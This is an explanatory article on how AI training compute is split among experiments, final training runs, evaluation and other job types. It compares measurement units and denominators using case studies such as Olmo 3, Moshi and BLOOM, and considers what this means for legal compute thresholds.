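# How AI training compute is divided among job types, and whether compute thresholds capture it

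## The kinds of job and the units that measure them

In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation needed to build or run a model. Developers do most of it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic steps at once, in clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands. A company building a language model uses its cluster to train the model it will release, but also to test ideas, search for good settings, produce training data, repair broken code and measure results.

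How the total is divided among these jobs matters for law as well as engineering. A compute threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties once a model's training compute passes a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP.

Published figures for how training compute is divided among job types vary widely. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of job records at Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that pretraining took 94% of the GPU time on the Kalos cluster. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the open-science laboratory Kyutai, and found that training the final models took under 4% of the project's compute. Both figures can be correct because they are shares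 of different totals and cover different jobs.

### From first idea to release

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a stage-by-stage account of the compute used for Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. That makes Olmo 3 a convenient guide to the job types. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

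Work on a model of this kind starts with *debugging*, which consists of short runs that show whether the code works at all. The team then runs experiments. A *hyperparameter sweep* is a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) or the batch size (how much data goes into each update). Five learning rates crossed with four batch sizes make twenty runs, and the team keeps the settings of one. An *ablation* is a run with one component changed or removed to measure what that component contributes. For example, a team might leave computer code out of the training text and see how much worse the model gets at mathematics. A *scaling experiment* is a series of small runs of increasing size from which the team predicts how a large run will behave. Scaling experiments let developers of ordinary language models test most ideas on small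 models, with little compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues point out that Kyutai had less scaling work to draw on, because few people had studied how speech-to-speech models scale.

Some of these runs fail, and the word "failed" has two meanings in the literature. López-Rauhut and colleagues use it for runs that performed too badly to help the team even choose between settings. In a cluster's scheduler log (the record of each job's owner, name, GPUs requested, start, end and exit state), a job counts as failed when the program stops with an error, which a broken network cable can cause even if the training was going well. The engineers then restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so one successful training run can include several failed jobs.

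Once the settings look right, the team starts the *final pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this run took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Two shorter stages followed. Mid-training used more carefully chosen data, and an extension stage taught the model to handle long documents of up to 65,000 tokens, according to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

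*Post-training* turns the resulting base model into a model people can use. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers; preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. Reinforcement learning combines two workloads: a generator produces the attempts, and a trainer uses them to update the weights. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. During post-training, the family splits into a reasoning variant and an instruction-following variant that share one base, so the "final run" is a branching chain of runs. From here on, *final training run* means the whole chain of pre-training and post-training that produces the weights the developer releases or deploys.

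Two more kinds of job run alongside these. *Synthetic data generation* uses existing models to write training examples. The Olmo team did this on a separate machine, the Frontier supercomputer, and used the output in several post-training stages. *Evaluation* scores a model on test questions, usually many times as a training run produces checkpoints. The way it is recorded varies. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, each evaluation was a separate job in the scheduler log, whereas much of Moshi's evaluation took place inside the training runs, so López-Rauhut and colleagues had to separate it out as a phase.

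Real projects don't follow this order so neatly. Each stage has its own settings and data, and Morrison and colleagues count at least six major cycles of experiments in the Olmo 3 pipeline, compared with one in a project that only pre-trains. Ablations can also come last. Most of Moshi's ran after the final model was finished, to support the claims in the published paper.

*Experiment compute* covers sweeps, ablations, scaling experiments, debugging, failed runs and unreleased models. *R&D compute* is experiment compute plus final training runs, data generation and evaluation during development. It excludes compute used to serve users.

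### Four units

The simplest unit is the number of jobs. It is easy to get from a log but is a poor measure of resource use, because most jobs are tiny. The median GPU job in the Shanghai records lasted two minutes.

A *GPU-hour* is one GPU allocated for one hour, so a run on 8 GPUs for 10 hours uses 80. Most studies of logs use this unit because schedulers record everything needed to calculate it. One weakness is that a GPU-hour counts the same whether the chip is busy or idle. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs assigned to the trainer sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the generator. Another is that GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable. Frontier's AMD processors each contain two dies that software treats as separate GPUs. Each die drew about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for each NVIDIA H100 on the main Olmo cluster. Morrison and colleagues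 therefore list the 4.9 million Frontier hours separately and do not add them to the other hours when calculating shares.

FLOP measure the arithmetic itself, which is why laws use them. No meter on the cluster reads out the total, and engineers estimate it from one of two directions. The European Commission (2025) sets out both in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The first starts from the hardware:

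C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the job achieved. One of the annex's examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on NVIDIA A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, its training compute is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

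U is the term most likely to be wrong, because monitoring software reports a different quantity under almost the same name. On Kalos the median "GPU utilisation" was 99%, but the typical activity of the processing cores inside the chips was nearer 40%, and the Shanghai study notes that the first number can be a weak indicator. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20% to 60% of peak as the usual range for training language models. Using 99% in the formula would therefore overstate the FLOP by a factor of about 1.7 to 5.

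The second formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

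This approximation ignores the extra computation that long texts require, which is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 operations using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed calculation. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, P must be the number of active parameters. Jobs that only generate text, such as synthetic data generation and most evaluation, have no backward pass, so the factor falls from 6 to 2.

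The hardware formula counts all the compute the chips performed but cannot separate tasks that shared a chip. The model formula can estimate compute for a particular stage if the parameters and tokens for that stage are known. Across 23 published models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a share of FLOP should have no more than two significant figures.

The last unit is money, which is often the only figure a company discloses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by running the hardware formula backwards. They divide the FLOP by the chip's peak rate, the utilisation and 3,600 seconds to get GPU-hours, then multiply by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Spending follows GPU-hours much more closely than FLOP, because an idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy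 one. Denain and Wu therefore warn that experiments, which involve waiting and crashes, may account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster on which a single tenant developed language models, is consistent with this. It found that large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small ones spent most of their time at low utilisation.

### One set of jobs, four answers

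An invented example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. A team builds a model with 4 billion parameters on GPUs that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, close to an H100 at 16-bit precision. It rents some on a long contract at $2 per GPU-hour for the final training run, and others at short notice at $3 per GPU-hour for everything else. The final pre-training run crashes three times, so the log lists it as four jobs.

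| Kind of job | Jobs | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging and evaluation | 900 (90%) | 5,000 (5%) | 5% | 0.09 × 10^22 (1%) | $15,000 (6%) |
| Sweeps, ablations, scaling experiments | 95 (9.5%) | 45,000 (45%) | 20% | 3.24 × 10^22 (34%) | $135,000 (54%) |
| Final pre-training | 4 (0.4%) | 40,000 (40%) | 40% | 5.76 × 10^22 (61%) | $80,000 (32%) |
| Final post-training | 1 (0.1%) | 10,000 (10%) | 10% | 0.36 × 10^22 (4%) | $20,000 (8%) |
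| **Final training run, both stages** | **0.5%** | **50%** | | **65%** | **40%** |

The pre-training row can be checked from both sides. On 200 GPUs it lasts 200 hours, or 720,000 seconds, and 200 × 720,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 is 5.76 × 10^22. If the model saw 2.4 trillion tokens, 6 × 4 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^12 gives the same number. (Real estimates seldom agree so well.)

The final training run makes up half a percent of the jobs, half of the GPU-hours, about two thirds of the FLOP and two fifths of the cost. Utilisation explains the whole difference between its shares of GPU-hours and FLOP, and the rental contracts explain the whole difference between its shares of GPU-hours and cost. Post-training, unlike pre-training, has a smaller share of the FLOP (under a twentieth) than of the GPU-hours (a tenth), because reinforcement learning leaves so many chips waiting.

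### Three denominators

A job type's share of compute also depends on the total it is measured against, and the literature uses three totals. One is the *project*, which covers every run that went into one model or family, from first experiment to release. It can be hard to decide when a project began. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so its logs include the early exploration. An institute working on its third language model uses lessons learned with an earlier project's compute, and López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest this as one reason why other projects report higher shares for their final runs.

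For a *cluster*, the whole is every job run on one set of machines over some months, regardless of project. It excludes work done elsewhere. For example, a log of the Olmo team's H100 cluster would contain no synthetic data generation, which made up nearly all of the team's jobs on Frontier.

For a *company*, the total is about a year of R&D compute across all projects, including basic research and models it never releases. Because a company pays for training months before the model comes out, Denain and Wu compare each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

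The final training run of the invented team has a different share under each. It is 50% of the project's GPU-hours and 100% of those on the block of GPUs under long contract, which ran nothing else. If the company spent another 300,000 GPU-hours that year on models it never released, the run is 12.5% of the company's total. A *final-run share*, final training compute divided by R&D compute, is therefore meaningful only for a stated project, cluster or company and a stated period.

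The Kalos and Moshi figures differ in this way, and also in their numerators. The Shanghai study sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as the job's name, so its pretraining category includes every pretraining job on the cluster, for any of the laboratory's models. The Moshi figure counts only one definitive run for each training phase of each component, as a share of the whole project. A large pretraining run that the developers later discarded would raise the Kalos figure and lower the Moshi figure.

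## What sweeps and scaling experiments cost in published studies

Experimenting on a small model saves compute because both the model and its training data are smaller. By the 6PD formula, training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the FLOP. A mistake at full size is also hard to undo. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers can typically train their largest models only once. A learning rate that is too high can make training diverge, with the model's errors growing instead of shrinking, and one that is too low slows progress.

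Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models, which they often do. The usual measure in pre-training is the *loss*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. The best settings also shift smoothly, often following a power law, in which each doubling of size multiplies the best setting by the same factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a team can fit the line to small runs and extend it to a large one.

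### A sweep, step by step

The largest published sweep of learning rates and batch sizes comes from the Chinese company StepFun. For *Predictable Scale* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues trained about 3,700 language models from scratch to find Step Law, a formula for choosing both settings.

They fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens, then chose eight learning rates, each about 1.4 times the one before, and eight batch sizes, doubling from about 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. A full grid has 64 combinations, and each requires training a separate model. Plotted over the grid, the final losses form a bowl with a fairly flat bottom, so settings close to the best ones give nearly the same loss. The lowest point on the grid shows the best learning rate and batch size for that one model size and number of training tokens.

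For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the team trained 120 models. One such run takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so all 120 take about 7 × 10^22, roughly the same as the model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens in the earlier example. Sweeping directly at the size of a commercial model would therefore be hopeless, and the team's next step was to fit a power law to the best points from many smaller grids:

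learning rate = 1.79 · P^(−0.713) · D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 · D^0.571

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To test the formulas, the team left the case with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens out of the fit. For that case, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The loss at these settings was within 0.1% of the lowest loss the exhaustive search found.

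The whole study used nearly a million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) and trained on about 100 trillion tokens. The dense models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts models had about 2.15 billion, of which at most 1.2 billion were active. These totals imply low utilisation, as is common for small jobs. The chips would have averaged only about a fifth of their peak rate even if every token had gone through a model with 1.2 billion active parameters, and most of the models were smaller.

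### A scaling experiment, step by step

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find out how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

The easiest of the three methods to follow uses nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Within each budget, the team trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that every run used the same compute. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones because they saw too little data. The lowest loss was in between, and the team found it by fitting a parabola. Across the nine budgets, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is the compute, so both should grow at about the same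 rate.

The team then extended the line to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They predicted that a model about four times smaller, trained on over four times as much data, would perform better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's use of the same method for Llama 3. The experiments ranged from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, while the final run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The fitted line predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The curves were flat enough near the optimum for Meta to settle on 405 billion parameters.

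Meta also wanted to predict benchmark scores, which loss alone does not give. The team first related training compute to the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, then related that probability to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family. The forecast for one science benchmark was only slightly too low, although the final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest scaling experiment.

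### Carrying settings over from a small model

A developer can also avoid fitting a line by building the small model so that its best settings are the same as the large model's. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a method for this called µTransfer. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate depends on the width, which is the number of values each layer passes on. In one simple network, it changed by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. µTransfer scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to its width, so that training changes every layer by a similar amount at any width. The best learning rate then barely changes with width, so the developer can tune a small proxy model and copy its settings to the large one.

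Tuning a 40-million-parameter proxy for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took 7% as much compute as one pre-training run. For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, which took about as much compute as one full training run. If tuning were the only experiment, the final run's share of compute would be 93% in the first case and 50% in the second. Tuning takes a smaller share for a larger model because the proxy can stay the same size while the target grows.

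*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) shows the same saving on a much smaller scale. Testing seven learning rates at full width took 191 minutes per run, a total of 22.3 GPU-hours. Testing them on a model a quarter as wide took 16 minutes per run, and one full-width run to check the best one brought the total to 5.1 GPU-hours, a saving of 77%.

The original method works best across widths, but a large model also trains on far more tokens than any proxy. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a step to account for this. Kim and colleagues were training a mixture-of-experts model for the Korean company Kakao, with 155 billion parameters (17 billion active), on 10 trillion tokens. They ran a small proxy five times and saved checkpoints, so that each run gave results for many token counts. They then fitted a line relating the best learning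 rate to the number of tokens and extended it to 10 trillion. The five runs took 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and searching across model sizes as well would have added another 24 × 10^22. They estimate that the final run took about 98 times as much compute as the proxy runs, but the 6PD formula with 17 billion active parameters gives only about 16 times. The proxy runs therefore used about 1% or 6% of the final run's compute, depending on the estimate.

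Transfer does not always work. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026), a study of an unusual kind of language model, swept settings on a model with 400 million parameters and tried to transfer them, but the baseline without transfer did best. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a large-scale check by Lingle that confirmed µTransfer's value but found it sensitive to some details of a model's design. A team with a new architecture may therefore need larger sweeps than a team that builds on a familiar one.

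### The largest stated budgets

Step Law's sequel, Part II of *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), used even more compute. It replaces the Chinchilla formula for loss with a more flexible one called Farseer. The team trained about 1,000 models, increasing parameters and tokens by a factor of about 1.4 at each step. This took roughly 3 million H100 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as the final pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The formula predicted the performance of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, over ten times larger than the largest model used in the fit, to within 0.47%.

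Reinforcement learning has fewer established rules to borrow. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips looking for some. They measured the pass rate, the share of held-out mathematics problems the model solved, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B is how steeply the pass rate climbs. Two methods can therefore differ in their ceiling (A) or in how quickly they approach it (B and C_mid).

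The team first compared design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by removing one component at a time, in ablations of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. This last run was about a quarter of the stated total, or a fifth if that total excludes it. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute, for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

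A stated budget can also leave out much of the work behind it. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, which covers the runs behind the published figures and an allowance for debugging and reruns, but not exploratory and failed runs that the paper did not use. The hybrid-architecture study's total of about 5,500 GPU-hours comes from the cluster's accounting and includes preliminary, failed and repeated jobs.

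The studies with the biggest budgets produced results that other teams can use for free. A developer who adopts the Step Law formula benefits from a million GPU-hours that appear only in StepFun's records. The cost of these studies is therefore a poor guide to what a developer typically spends on each model.

### The cost of a series

A simple formula shows when experiments become expensive relative to the final run. Suppose a team makes n runs at each of several sizes, where size means the compute of one run. Each of the largest experiments costs a fraction f of the final run, and each step down is cheaper by a factor r. The total, measured in final runs, is

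n·f + n·f/r + n·f/r² + … = n·f·r/(r − 1)

Doubling both the parameters and the tokens at each step gives r = 4. The sum has infinitely many terms, but at r = 4 the first four sizes make up 99.6% of it. If the series and the final run were the only jobs, the final-run share would be 1 divided by (1 + the total).

The table assumes n = 20 and r = 4 in every row. The values of f for named models come from the studies above, but the run counts are assumed, so the shares illustrate the formula and are not estimates for those projects.

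| Largest experiments | f | Cost of series, in final runs | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Llama 3's scaling experiments | 0.026% | 0.007 | 99% |
| As in Chinchilla's nine budgets | 0.5% | 0.14 | 88% |
| Example | 1% | 0.27 | 79% |
| Example | 10% | 2.7 | 27% |
| As in ScaleRL's ablations | 16% | 4.3 | 19% |

The small runs add little to the total compute of a scaling series. When each size uses four times the compute of the one below it (r = 4), the largest size accounts for three quarters of the total. The spacing also matters little, since the total only falls from 2 to 1.1 times the compute of the largest size as r goes from 2 to 10. The total depends mainly on how many runs the team makes near the largest size and how close that size is to the final model.

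A careful team therefore makes many small runs and few big ones. With f = 10%, cutting the largest size from 20 runs to 3 lowers the compute for the series from 2.7 final runs to about 1, and raises the final-run share from 27% to 51%. But a real project has more than one question to answer. Meta, for example, repeated its scaling experiments for different mixtures of training data. Five separate series at f = 1% use as much compute as 1.3 final runs and leave a final-run share of 43%, before counting debugging, failed runs and unreleased models.

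### When small runs mislead

There is good evidence that small experiments sometimes give the wrong answer, so developers can't count on keeping f tiny. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, for ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose Chinchilla study replaced that rule, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed the error partly to the use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, and noted that most of the earlier runs were much smaller than theirs, many with under 100 million parameters. Their own rule may also need revising. In the Farseer study, Li and colleagues found that the usual reading of it, about 20 tokens per parameter, holds only for moderate budgets of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, and that larger runs need more tokens per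 parameter.

In reinforcement learning, a method can look better in a short run and lose in a long one. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches often led early on but reached a lower ceiling, while letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. A team judging by early results alone would have chosen wrongly both times. Fitting the whole curve helps because it can reveal a higher ceiling before the better method has pulled ahead.

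This study also has the closest case to an improvement that appears only at larger scale. Running the last step of the model's calculation in higher numerical precision made little difference to the finished ScaleRL recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped on a larger mixture-of-experts model. The two models differ in design as well as size, so size may not be the reason. An improvement can also disappear at larger scale. Finishing Llama 3's pre-training on the practice problems from a school mathematics benchmark improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 24% but had a negligible effect on the 405-billion-parameter model.

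Larger experiments reduce this risk but use more compute. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its error on a 6.4-billion-parameter model was 0.6%. Including models of up to 5.4 billion parameters cut the error to 0.06%. Reinforcement learning seems to need experiments even closer to full size. Khatri and colleagues forecast the 100,000-hour run by fitting their curve to its first 50,000 hours, so they extrapolated compute by only a factor of 2, compared with 3,800 for Llama 3's pre-training. If developers cannot forecast reinforcement learning from much smaller runs, its growth will raise f and lower the final-run share.

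## Projects logged from first experiment to release

A published experiment budget covers the runs behind one research question. Calculating the total compute used to develop a model requires adding up every run, including abandoned ones, and few developers have disclosed enough to do that. The most detailed account is of Moshi, Kyutai's speech model. Less detailed accounts exist for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, and for two generations of the Allen Institute's Olmo models. Across these accounts, the final run's share of total compute ranges from under 4% to about two thirds.

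### What Kyutai logged

Moshi can listen and speak at the same time, and it answers with a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Kyutai developed it over nine months, in four modules. The main model has 7 billion parameters and reads and writes speech as tokens. Mimi, the tokenizer, converts sound waves into those tokens and back. Helium, a text model that Kyutai trained from scratch, supplied the starting weights for the main model's language-model backbone. The last module, a data generator, turned conversation scripts into synthetic speech for fine-tuning.

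Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues logs of 3,534 individual training runs for the tokenizer, the main model and the data generator. For the backbone, it gave only the total compute and the compute of the final run. The overall total was 3.26 million H100 GPU-hours, or 372 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU running for 8,760 hours).

The researchers sorted this compute by purpose. The GPU-hours below follow from their percentages.

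| Purpose | Share of compute | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% | 2.3 million |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 360,000 |
| Failed runs | 10% | 330,000 |
| Debugging | 3.9% | 130,000 |
| Final training | under 4% | 120,000 |

Design and tuning, the largest category, is also the vaguest. It includes hyperparameter sweeps, changes to the architecture, and directions the team explored and later dropped. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish in principle between free-ranging research and structured development, such as sweeps and scaling experiments, but they do not divide the 71% between the two, so there is no figure for Moshi's sweeps alone.

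The runs are also sorted by module and stage of training. The *experimentation* stage, which covers exploratory runs from before the team had settled on an architecture, used 25% of the project's compute. These runs make up at most a little over a third of the design and tuning category. Much of the rest of that category came from stages in which the team already knew roughly what it was building. In *pre-training*, the main model learned from 7 million hours of audio. In *post-training*, it learned when to speak and when to listen. In *fine-tuning*, it learned from 20,000 hours of synthetic speech to act as an assistant.

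Some of the study's figures include the backbone and others exclude it, which matters most for the final-run share. The backbone took 14% of the project's compute, and its final run took 15.5% of that, or 2.2% of the project's total. That run accounts for 57% of all final training, so the final runs of all four modules used about 3.8% of the project's compute. Excluding the backbone lowers the final-run share to about 1.9%. The other percentages in the table also include the backbone. Since Kyutai did not share its individual runs, any failed backbone runs presumably count as design and tuning.

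The number of runs, the project's timeline and the distribution of compute across runs all exclude the backbone. According to its caption, a breakdown of compute within the runs also excludes it: 90% went to training itself, 2.8% to validation (regular checks on held-out data) and 7.2% to evaluation on test data. About a quarter of the evaluation compute produced samples for people to judge. However, the study equates validation and evaluation with "over 35 GPU-years", and 10% of the compute is that much only if the total includes the backbone.

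The study also attributes around 4% of Moshi's environmental impact to final training, but the researchers calculated this share from GPU-hours. Kyutai had no power readings for past runs, so they assumed that every GPU-hour used the same amount of electricity. They warn that this may overstate the electricity used by debugging and early experiments, which tend to keep chips less busy.

### Many small runs and a few very large ones

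About 13% of the logged runs (roughly 460) took more than a GPU-month each, or about 730 GPU-hours, and together they used 89% of the compute. The 19 largest, each above three GPU-years, used 30% of the total. Another 42% of the runs took less than a GPU-day each and together barely affected the total. The project began with many short runs on a few GPUs, but most of the compute went to a small number of large runs, especially long pre-training runs.

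Failed runs and ablations used similar amounts of compute, although there were far more failed runs. Kyutai had 1,472 of them, 42% of all runs in the log. The team cancelled most of them quickly, and only four exceeded a GPU-year. The average failed run used about 220 GPU-hours. The 80 ablation runs averaged around 4,500 GPU-hours, and 13 exceeded a GPU-year. Kyutai could therefore have saved as much compute by running its ablations at a smaller scale as by preventing nearly every failure. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest smaller ablations, since most comparisons would also work on smaller models or after fewer training steps.

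Some of Kyutai's experiments were about as large as the final run or larger. Pre-training the main model took 35% of the project's compute, or about 130 GPU-years, and the final run used 3.9% of that, or about 5 GPU-years. Runs above 5 GPU-years made up 43% of this pre-training compute, or about 56 GPU-years, equivalent to eleven final runs. In the series formula from the previous section, *f*, the size of the largest experiments relative to the final run, is therefore about 100%, compared with 0.026% for Llama 3.

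### The familiar parts and the new ones

For each module and training stage, López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated how much of the compute went to the final run.

| Module | Stage | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Training | 15.5% |
| Data generator | Post-training | 10.6% |
| Data generator | Fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Main model | Pre-training | 3.9% |
| Main model | Fine-tuning | 2.0% |
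| Main model | Post-training | 0.9% |
| Tokenizer | Training | 0.9% |

The backbone's total compute was about 6.5 times that of its final run. For the main model, Moshi, it was about 40 times, with all stages combined. The researchers attribute the difference to Moshi's novelty, since it was arguably the first model to go directly from speech to speech.

If every module had needed only 6.5 times the compute of its final runs, the project would have taken about 0.8 million GPU-hours instead of 3.26 million.

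The data generator, a variant of the main model with slightly different post-training and fine-tuning, provides a closer comparison. Its final-run share in post-training was 10.6%, compared with 0.9% for the main model. The same people trained both models on the same cluster with the same logging, so none of those factors can explain the twelvefold difference. But the team trained the generator after designing the main model, when they had already answered most of the design questions. If Kyutai had built the generator a year later as a separate project, its log would have recorded a final-run share of around 10% and none of the earlier work that made this possible.

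The novelty explanation fits the tokenizer less well. López-Rauhut and colleagues class it with the backbone as one of the more standard modules, which needed no exploratory stage, yet only 0.9% of its compute went to the final run. Many of the project's smallest runs were tokenizer runs. A team can repeat a run many times when each one takes little compute, whether or not the design is new.

### BLOOM and the choice of chip

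BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) puts the final run at 1.08 million GPU-hours over 118 days. All the workshop's jobs on Jean Zay took 3.46 million GPU-hours, so the final run accounted for 31% of the total.

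That percentage combines about 2.2 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA V100s with 1.24 million on the newer and faster A100s. The final run used only A100s and took 87% of all the A100 hours, so most of the experiments ran on the slower chips. The final run's share of energy was higher, at 37%. Its share of FLOP was probably higher still, because an A100 does more arithmetic per watt. The energy figures are based on the chips' rated power because the researchers could not track actual consumption throughout.

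The breakdown by energy also shows how large BLOOM's experiments were.

| Job | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| Final 176-billion-parameter model | 37% |
| 104-billion-parameter model | 23% |
| 1-billion-parameter model | 14% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 7% |
| Other models | 6% |
| Benchmarking, data processing and similar jobs | 5% |
| 6-billion-parameter model | 4% |
| Evaluation | 4% |

The work on the 104-billion-parameter model alone used 62% as much energy as the final run. The rows below the first cover more than experiments, because BigScience also released some of the smaller models, including one with about 1 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. If a final run is one whose weights the developer releases, part of the energy for these models counts as final training. The published categories do not separate these models' release runs from trials, but counting all the energy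 in the 1-billion and "other models" rows would raise the final-run share to at most 56%.

BLOOM's total also covers only one machine, the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits the company's team with providing and paying for all other infrastructure. Counting any GPU time used there would lower the final run's share of the total.

The distinction between a project and its final run matters when estimating costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) checked its estimates against BLOOM's grant of about €3 million, which also paid for experiments. The study used the final run's 37% share of energy to attribute about $1.2 million to that run, which lay between its two estimates of roughly $0.8 million and $2 million. Comparing the estimates with the whole grant would have made both look far too low.

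The project's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), also gives 37% for the final run's share of emissions. It compares this with OPT, a Meta model of similar size, whose developers said that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled the total carbon footprint. That would put OPT's final-run share at about 50%, but that figure is a round number. Meta published a logbook of its engineers' comments during OPT's development, but López-Rauhut and colleagues note that it does not quantify the incidents it records.

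### A misquoted half

The Allen Institute's earlier models have the highest final-run share, and later papers have often misstated it. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, studied models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. They recorded the GPUs' power use on one server during each run and scaled it up to all the servers involved. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours, and the final runs used 913. The final runs therefore accounted for two thirds of the total energy, and development accounted for one third, or about 50% as much as final training.

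*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites the same work for the claim that such extra runs can make up at least half of the total footprint. The institute's later paper on Olmo 3 restates the earlier result as about 50% of total compute and describes a rise to 82%. Measured in energy, the original figures show a steeper rise, from 33% to 81%.

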